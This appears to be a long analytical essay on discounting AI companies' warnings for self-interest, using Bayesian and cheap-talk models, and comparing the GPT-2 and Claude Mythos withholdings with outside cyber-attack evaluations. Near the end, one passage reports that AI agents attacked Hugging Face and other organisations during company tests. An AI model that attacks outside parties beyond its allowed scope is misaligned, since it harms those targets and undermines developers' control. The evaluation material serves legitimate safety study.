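Hubinger answered the resignation post within a day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began improving themselves.

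### Whether insiders are really silent

Hubinger's post counts against the view that money keeps insiders quiet. He described a failing in his own field while still working for Anthropic, about two months before the company sold shares to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that he might have complicated the offering. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Insiders can evidently speak up, at least at a company that has built its reputation on caution. It may be harder at Nvidia or Meta, where an employee would be contradicting the head of the company.

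Kantrowitz notes that people who leave can also benefit from public alarm, but adds that this does not make their warnings invalid. Coxon now plans to work for a non-profit organisation, perhaps on AI safety, and Kokotajlo runs a group that forecasts the effects of AI. Both will find it easier to raise money and win attention if people remain worried. But a pretraining researcher at a company about to go public at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars would almost certainly make more money by staying and saying nothing.

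The claim that executives know of worse dangers than they admit needs better evidence than Coxon's word. Internal documents eventually provided such evidence about tobacco and oil companies, but the private messages that have emerged from OpenAI's early years mostly match what its founders were saying in public at the time. There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that pay and contracts discourage insiders from volunteering bad news, because OpenAI's exit agreement did so in writing.

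Huang's suspicion of ulterior motives also applies to Huang himself. A listener who ignores Amodei because he owns AI stock cannot consistently take comfort from Huang or LeCun. If she ignores everyone with a large stake, she is left with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks extinction is a real possibility, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who doubts that today's systems are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is close.

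## How far an interest should discount a warning

An umbrella seller who forecasts rain does not make rain less likely. Anyone who concludes from his trade that the day will be dry commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of its source. But if he forecasts rain every morning, his customers learn nothing about today's weather from his forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss AI executives' warnings in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that accompanies their book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that whether company heads can raise money by talking about danger tells us a little about how far to trust them. But the danger would be the same whether or not talking about it was profitable, so they urge readers to examine the arguments about AI instead of the people making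 them.

The logic is sound, but most people cannot work out for themselves whether anyone could control a machine much cleverer than its makers, so they have to decide whom to believe. A speaker's financial interest is one of the few relevant facts they can easily look up.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns much the same list into questions for policymakers.

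Goldman thinks that a listener with no other information should trust an unbiased expert more than one with a clear bias. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' researchers need not have lied, since a company may mainly sponsor studies of drugs it expects to do well. Either way, a reader learns little from another favourable company study but a great deal from an unfavourable one.

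This test is less useful when both sides have something to gain, as Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang do. Goldman also worries about field-wide bias. Researchers who compete for money may get into the habit of exaggerating their findings to outsiders, and a newcomer will struggle to notice because the other experts she consults do the same. This could be true of AI safety researchers, who get more funding when people are worried, and of researchers who need investors to believe that AI will be useful.

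A listener who cannot fully follow two experts' arguments can still use them to judge which expert to trust. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes that as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He warns that a practised debater can give the same impression, which matters when judging chief executives who give interviews often.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert could make that forecast in 2001, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it. People will likewise be able to check an executive's forecast of what AI models will do next year. They can't check a forecast of human extinction in time to use the answer, so a good record on forecasts that can be checked has to stand in for the missing record on extinction.

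### What a warning adds to belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an interest should matter. The following numbers are invented. A listener starts with a 20% belief that AI poses a serious danger. If it does, an executive who can see the evidence will warn the public with a probability of 0.9. Warning is also good for business, so he would warn with a probability of 0.6 even if the danger were not serious. After hearing him, she should raise her belief to 27%:

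(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

If warning cost him money instead, so that he would do it with a probability of only 0.1 when the danger was not serious, the same words should raise her belief to 69%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%.

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of a warning, which is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. An interest in warning brings the ratio closer to 1, where a warning would be no evidence either way, but does not by itself push it below 1. Critics who treat a company's warnings as a sign that AI is harmless therefore need a further argument, that companies warn more when there is less to fear. They might say that a company talks about danger most when its products are disappointing.

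The second calculation assumes that the cost deters only people with nothing to warn about, but a real cost would also silence many who are worried. If only 30% of worried people spoke up, along with 3% of people who weren't worried, a warning would raise the listener's belief from 20% to about 71%, but silence would lower it only to about 15%. The silence of employees who would lose their shares by speaking is therefore poor evidence that they aren't worried.

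A costly signal is an act that is credible because someone who did not hold the belief it expresses would find it too difficult or expensive. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with an argument about education. If studying is easier for able people than for others, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works only if it is harder to send for someone who is pretending. Paying for a conference on extinction doesn't meet that condition, because an AI company could afford it just as easily if it only wanted good publicity.

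The equity Jacob Coxon lost by resigning from Anthropic is better evidence of his sincerity than of the danger. A listener can learn about the danger from his loss only if he would have stayed had the evidence been reassuring. Otherwise, his resignation was equally likely whether the evidence was alarming or reassuring, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Goldman used the same ratio to work out how much evidence a second expert adds to a first. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The same is true of a less loyal follower who is 80% likely to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong.

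When several speakers all gain by warning, it matters a great deal whether they reached their views independently. Ten executives who did so, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise the listener's belief from 20% to about 94%. If nine of them merely repeated the tenth, it would rise only to 27%, the same as after one warning. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction fall somewhere between these cases. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories were academics, politicians and others without the executives' interest. That makes the statement stronger evidence, though the signatories may also have influenced one another. Goldman holds that an expert's agreement counts for more when the expert has checked another's reasons for flaws and found none.

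### When talk is cheap

The Bayesian calculation treats the chance of a warning as fixed, but in practice a speaker thinks about how the listener will react, and the listener knows this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation as cheap talk, meaning a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. The speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message. The listener then chooses an action that affects them both.

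In a simple version, the danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants her level of precaution to match the danger, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a small amount *b*, his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution she takes and the level that person wanted. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* gives the example of a financial adviser who always wants his client to invest more than is best for her.

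The speaker in this game cannot keep reporting the exact danger honestly. If the listener believed every number, he would add *b* to the truth, she would learn to subtract *b*, and he would then add more. But he can stay honest if he tells her only which of several ranges the danger falls in, because naming the next range up would make her overreact by more than he wants.

The number of different messages he can credibly send is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. The ranges divide at 0.133 and 0.467:

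| Message | Actual danger | Precaution the listener takes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The listener takes the midpoint of each range because she knows only that the danger lies within it. The ranges meet where the speaker has no preference between the two neighboring messages. When the danger is 0.133, for example, he would like a precaution of 0.183, which is halfway between the precautions of 0.067 and 0.3 that those messages would lead to. If his bias doubles to 0.1, he can send only two credible messages. Once it reaches 0.25, he can send no credible message, and the listener should ignore him.

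The ranges also get wider towards the top, so a speaker who leans towards alarm is vaguest when he is most alarmed. A "high" warning in this example covers more than half the scale. A speaker who leans towards reassurance, such as a chip-maker who wants sales to continue, is instead vaguest when he is reassuring. On average, both speaker and listener would do better if the speaker could commit to telling the exact truth, so even a biased executive has a reason to let other people check what he says.

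The model assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. With AI executives she often knows neither, since a warning may help a company raise money but also lead to a lawsuit. A person who automatically discounts everything Amodei says about extinction assumes that his interests favour alarm, and could be correcting in the wrong direction.

The game also happens only once, while real executives speak for years and can lose their reputation if events prove them wrong. That gives them a reason to be careful in what they say about next year's models, but a much weaker reason when they warn about a catastrophe with no date. Other claims are not cheap talk, because outsiders can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold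 information but cannot lie. Listeners should then be suspicious of silence. If a company could easily publish a test result but doesn't, they can reasonably guess that the result is unflattering.

The simple game also has only one speaker. When several speakers have conflicting interests, a listener can learn a lot from the points on which they agree. If Amodei and Huang both said that an incident was serious, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to a shared wish to slow AI, because Huang has strong reasons to want the opposite.

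### How people respond to interested advice

Both calculations describe what a careful listener should do. Experiments show that real listeners account for a speaker's interests, but not very well.

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Participants evidently considered what each man stood to gain, as someone applying Bayes' rule would. But the experiment measured how far they changed their minds, not whether their views became more accurate. A speaker who knows about this effect can also try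 to appear to be arguing against his own interest. Whether an AI executive's warning has the effect depends on whether his audience thinks fear hurts or helps sales.

The idea that people trust a speaker who admits the other side's points goes back to research on American soldiers by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), in *Experiments on Mass Communication*. *The Communication* reports that two groups of 214 soldiers heard arguments about how soon the war with Japan would end after Germany surrendered, while a control group of 197 heard none. One group heard only the arguments for the main conclusion, and the other also heard arguments against it. The lecture notes *Mass media effects* summarise the result: the one-sided version worked better on soldiers who already agreed, and the two-sided version on those who did not. An AI company that talks about danger may therefore win over sceptics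 and put off enthusiasts. It would have that effect whether or not its account of the danger was accurate, so the admission alone is not a sign of accuracy.

Suspicion may also wear off. Hovland and his colleagues found that some opinions moved further towards the speaker's position after a delay than they had at first. One explanation they considered, which Hovland and Weiss (1951) later investigated, was that people discount a speaker whose motives they distrust, then remember what he said but forget who said it. Seven later attempts to reproduce this "sleeper effect" failed, though other psychologists have since produced it under particular conditions. A warning may therefore persuade some people after they forget their doubts about who gave it, but this doesn't happen reliably.

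### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the listener make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave the listener worse off. In their experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. The estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. They earned more for accurate guesses. Cain gives the full results in his doctoral dissertation.

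Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups the estimator saw a note disclosing this in large type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Cain also paid the advisers to give an honest private estimate. Those with a hidden conflict had inflated their advice by $3.32 over that estimate, and those with a disclosed conflict by $7.10.

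The estimators did not correct for this. Their average error rose from $5.14 when the conflict was hidden to $6.69 when they knew about it. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the advisers earned more. One weakness is that nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down could end up further away. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

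*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Disclosure also seems to ease their consciences, since a listener who has been warned can look after herself. In a follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical when the adviser had first disclosed his interest. A smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure because they feared obvious exaggeration would backfire.

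Listeners can also feel pressure to go along with an adviser who has disclosed an interest. In another experiment, advisers could win a prize only if the other person chose the worse of two dice games. Among people advised to choose the worse game, 52% did so when they did not know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did when he disclosed it. Those who knew trusted him less, but did not want to imply that he was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when they chose in private or had time to think. Someone reading an interview with Sam Altman at home is unlikely to feel much of this pressure, but a senator meeting him in person might.

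The legal scholar Christopher Robertson found that disclosing a conflict of interest improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. In one of the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, disclosure helped only if people received both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The public debate about AI rarely meets those conditions. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. But clients can eventually check an adviser's estimate by counting the coins, and nobody can check an estimated probability of extinction that way.

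### What happened when auditors stopped working for polluters

Governments can also change what the speaker gains. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants with high pollution potential there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

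The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

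Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that did not choose or pay them, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

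The experiment is most relevant to claims that someone can recheck, such as whether a model broke out of a test environment. It also shows that an outsider's independence depends on more than access. This applies to embedded evaluators, who assess unreleased models from inside an AI company. If the company chooses, pays and can replace them, they are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors were under the old system.

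## Two warnings put to the test: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a new AI model and declined to release it to the public because people might misuse it. These two warnings were about models that already existed, and outsiders later tested both, whereas nobody can yet check an executive's forecast of extinction.

Each company made a claim about what its model could do, forecast some harm, and decided who could use it. Each of these judgments can be right even if the others are wrong. A chemist who locks up a new solvent may be right that it burns easily but wrong that anyone would have started a fire with it. Locking it up may still have been sensible, because she could not know in advance that no one would.

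### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) lists ways people might misuse such systems, including writing misleading news, impersonating others online and automating spam or abusive posts. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version. The company said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and it knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

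OpenAI's claims about GPT-2's abilities were modest. The company thought many samples came close to human quality, but said the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Later research supported the claim that GPT-2 could be convincing. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

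By then OpenAI had released the model in four stages. The February version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one half the full size in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse. It also let partner institutions study the larger versions before the public could use them.

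The harm OpenAI had warned about did not occur. By November, the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam, though it admitted it could not know about every threat. GPT-2 therefore became the critics' standard example of a false alarm. In her column on Mythos for The Straits Times, Parmy Olson recalls that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about what the company was building.

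Olson is right about the outcome, but OpenAI had described misuses it could "imagine" and had not predicted a disaster. Almost nothing can refute a warning that something could happen, so OpenAI also deserves little credit for it as a forecast. Its broader expectation that language models would make fake text cheaper to produce was correct, but that happened mainly because of much better models than GPT-2.

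The best defence of the decision to withhold GPT-2 is that OpenAI could publish the model later but could not take it back once it was out. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so waiting nine months cost it almost nothing, and a small chance of serious misuse was enough to justify the delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the choice at the time, partly because fake media had never been so easy to generate. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent, because it expected later models to be more dangerous and thought AI researchers needed practice in deciding what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already had. Afterwards, OpenAI judged that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating, although it was assessing its own work.

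The later stages of GPT-2's release protected hardly anyone. By August, five other groups had reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The half-size version that OpenAI released that month scored 6.72 for credibility, only 0.19 points below the full model. Other groups then released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release. The first months of caution were reasonable given what OpenAI knew, but the last three served mainly to demonstrate the process. Because OpenAI gave up so little by delaying, the delay was also weak evidence of what it believed.

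### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both signed the February 2019 post about GPT-2. Seven years later, Anthropic, which they had since co-founded, made a similar announcement about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's warning first reached the public by accident, when a draft blog post leaked from a badly configured website. In the draft, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it expected a wave of models able to exploit software flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The leak is only weak evidence against a planned publicity campaign, because Anthropic had evidently written the post for publication.

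Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

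Anthropic gave outsiders ways to check some of these claims. It described in detail some flaws that the makers of the affected software had already repaired. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document and changes if the document does. Once the makers had repaired those flaws, Anthropic could publish the details, and anyone could check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had not written them afterwards.

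The forecast was that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The claim about spread can be tested by seeing whether other developers soon build comparable models, but the word "could" again makes the claim about damage hard to refute.

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and it intended to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Many people remember the company as having called Mythos too dangerous to release, which is a broader claim than the one it made.

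### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. It began with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, were among the partners.

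Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave another $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. When the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. The arrangement was therefore both a donation and a free trial for some of the world's largest buyers of software. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if its prices exceeded the cost of running the model.

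Altman criticized the arrangement that month on the podcast Core Memory. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and then adds, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

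Altman's joke reversed the direction of the money, since Anthropic had offered the $100 million to its partners. But he was right that a company could profit from protecting customers against a capability it had just advertised. He was also selling a competing model, and he had given similar warnings since 2015. In 2023, as The Straits Times recalled, he said "We face existential risk". OpenAI had also attracted attention by withholding GPT-2. None of this makes his charge false, but his own company could equally have used the technique he described.

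### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the first detailed independent account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. Anthropic's next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

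AISI qualified this result. It had told the model to attack and given it network access, the simulated company had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation.

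In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the second simulation in three of ten. The earlier version had completed the 32-step attack in three of ten, but the difference could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. Its success in the second simulation is better evidence of a real improvement.

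AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, so another company had matched Anthropic's April result within weeks. This supports Anthropic's prediction that the capability would spread quickly and weakens the impression that Mythos was uniquely dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use the flaw in an attack. On an index built from about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal because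 they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos rather than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of access, so they were also searching much harder. That would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them than earlier tools.

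Epoch AI summarised the mixed experiences of software makers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and other leading models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received early access from Anthropic. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against attacks, so it benefits if customers think the threat has grown.

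The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. They had already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. This is good evidence that Mythos is not much better at finding flaws, but only for code that other AI tools have already searched. Developers who have never used such tools could still learn a great deal from Mythos.

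AISLE, a start-up, argued that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. AISLE's result suggests that Anthropic made the gap between Mythos and existing tools look wider than it was. It does not show that a small model could have done the same work, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both Anthropic and OpenAI belong, testified that these capabilities followed a long-standing trend and were not "an unexpected jump", though it considered the risks credible.

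Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concluded that it was a clear advance in exploiting them and that its abilities were not just "hype". There is good evidence for the claim about exploiting flaws. Mythos was also very capable at finding them, but older models were already good at this, and its main advantages may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

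### The release in June

On 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Sharon Goldman (2026) of Fortune noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), advertised "Mythos-level capabilities" to all its customers, using a name that the public had first heard in a warning.

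Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of inconsistency. Tech Brew observed that the company had spent two months calling Mythos too dangerous to release. It now charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic answered that it had not released the same thing. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched on the same day, shared an underlying model, but Fable had classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests. When someone asked about a sensitive subject in cybersecurity, the system passed the question to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacked those classifiers, only to selected partners. Restricting Mythos 5 while selling Fable 5 is consistent,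 provided that users can't easily get around the classifiers.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because Anthropic had already said in April that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards. But it leaves open whether the safeguards work. AISI's April and May tests measured what Mythos could do when told to attack, not whether Fable's classifiers could stop a determined attacker. The public therefore had independent evidence that the model was dangerous, but had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that it had become safe to sell. Anthropic was about to list its shares, so it had a strong interest in concluding that the model was safe to sell after two months.

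One of Fable's restrictions also gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious. Goldman reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how useful the model was for AI research, and reversed the policy within a day of the launch. Such a limit could slow dangerous progress, but it could also slow competitors. If the company hides the limit, users cannot judge which purpose it serves, object to it, or choose another model because of it.

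The company kept the version without classifiers restricted, but it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing and later let security teams apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price for approved users of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost. Anthropic would be unlikely to have sold Fable to everyone and offered Mythos to more organisations at a lower price if its purpose had been to keep powerful AI in a few hands, as Altman suggested. Its conduct is consistent with caution, but also with wanting to earn money from the model as soon as it could defend doing so.

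### Harm since the warning

By November 2026, a wave of AI-discovered flaws was putting software makers under severe pressure, but there was much less evidence of the attacks Anthropic had feared. In October, Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes for its products, about ten times the usual number, according to CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian summary of *New York Times* reporting. Security professionals called the month "Black October".

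A series of failures followed within a week. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November, the US aviation authority halted flights nationwide on the 13th, and a bank, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, warned of a "vulnpocalypse". In a post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, she wrote that AI had helped triple the number of flaws people were discovering, and that attackers could use them far faster than makers could repair them.

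She also accepted that most of the failures seemed to come from bad updates. American officials found no sign of hackers. Of the recent failures, only the NSA's had a publicly known link to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The agency had been repairing its systems because of a flaw found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and denied any connection with AI, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

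If rushed fixes caused some of these failures, people trying to defend their systems did part of the damage. Project Glasswing may have added to the rush by helping its members find so many flaws, although nobody has shown that it caused any particular failure. Anthropic had foreseen that software makers would need to change how they made and installed fixes, but its warning was mainly about attackers. Experts cited by CNews said most real attacks still used old flaws that companies had neglected to fix.

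The clearest attacks by AI models on outsiders in 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude hacked other organisations. In April, Anthropic had emphasised the danger of hostile governments and criminals obtaining such models, but had said much less about developers losing control of them during tests.

Anthropic's prediction that the capability would spread has held up well, while its forecast of severe damage remains unproven. The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence against Anthropic's warning than it was against OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. OpenAI eventually released the full model to everyone, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could try. Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale without its safeguards, and its partners spent the intervening months repairing the software that an attacker would have targeted.

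## Whether warnings raise or lower a company's value

A company profits from a warning if customers buy more afterwards or investors pay more for its shares. Fear may give some people a reason to buy AI shares, though Alex Kantrowitz argued that it is a poor way to attract investors.

### Why frightened investors might buy AI shares

A translator who expects AI to take her work can protect herself a little by buying shares in AI companies. If AI does take her work, the shares will probably have risen by the time she most needs the money. She might therefore pay more for them than their likely profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

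*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) puts this idea into a mathematical model of share prices. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the paper from his outline. He warns in a preface that one proposition, about when investors would want to block AI, is wrong as written. The results on share prices do not depend on it.

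With the paper's main values, the model works like this:

1. A typical household owns shares but also depends on wages. It cannot buy the private stakes that founders and early investors hold in AI companies.
2. In each period, roughly a year, there is a small chance of a "singularity", which here means a sudden leap in AI's productivity.
3. The leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).
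4. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Because the economy has also grown, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times.
5. The household is poorer, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.16 times as much to it as before (1 ÷ 0.75⁴). The power of four reflects how strongly it dislikes risk.

AI shares therefore pay best when the household needs money most. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

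Extinction changes the result because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. An investor gains nothing by preparing for that outcome, so the more likely it is, the less AI shares are worth as insurance. The price of a share satisfies this equation:

v = 0.905 × [0.99 × (1 + v) + 0.01 × (1 − x) × 3.16 × G × (1 + v′)]

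Here *v* is the share's price for each dollar of its current dividend, and *v′* is the same ratio after a leap. *G* is the growth in dividends from step 4, and *x* is the chance that a leap kills everyone. The 0.905 allows for impatience and ordinary economic growth. Solving the equation for several beliefs about AI gives these prices:

| What investors believe | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
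| No leap will happen | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% chance a year, never fatal | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% chance a year, fatal half the time | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| 1% chance a year, always fatal | 8.6 | 8.6 |

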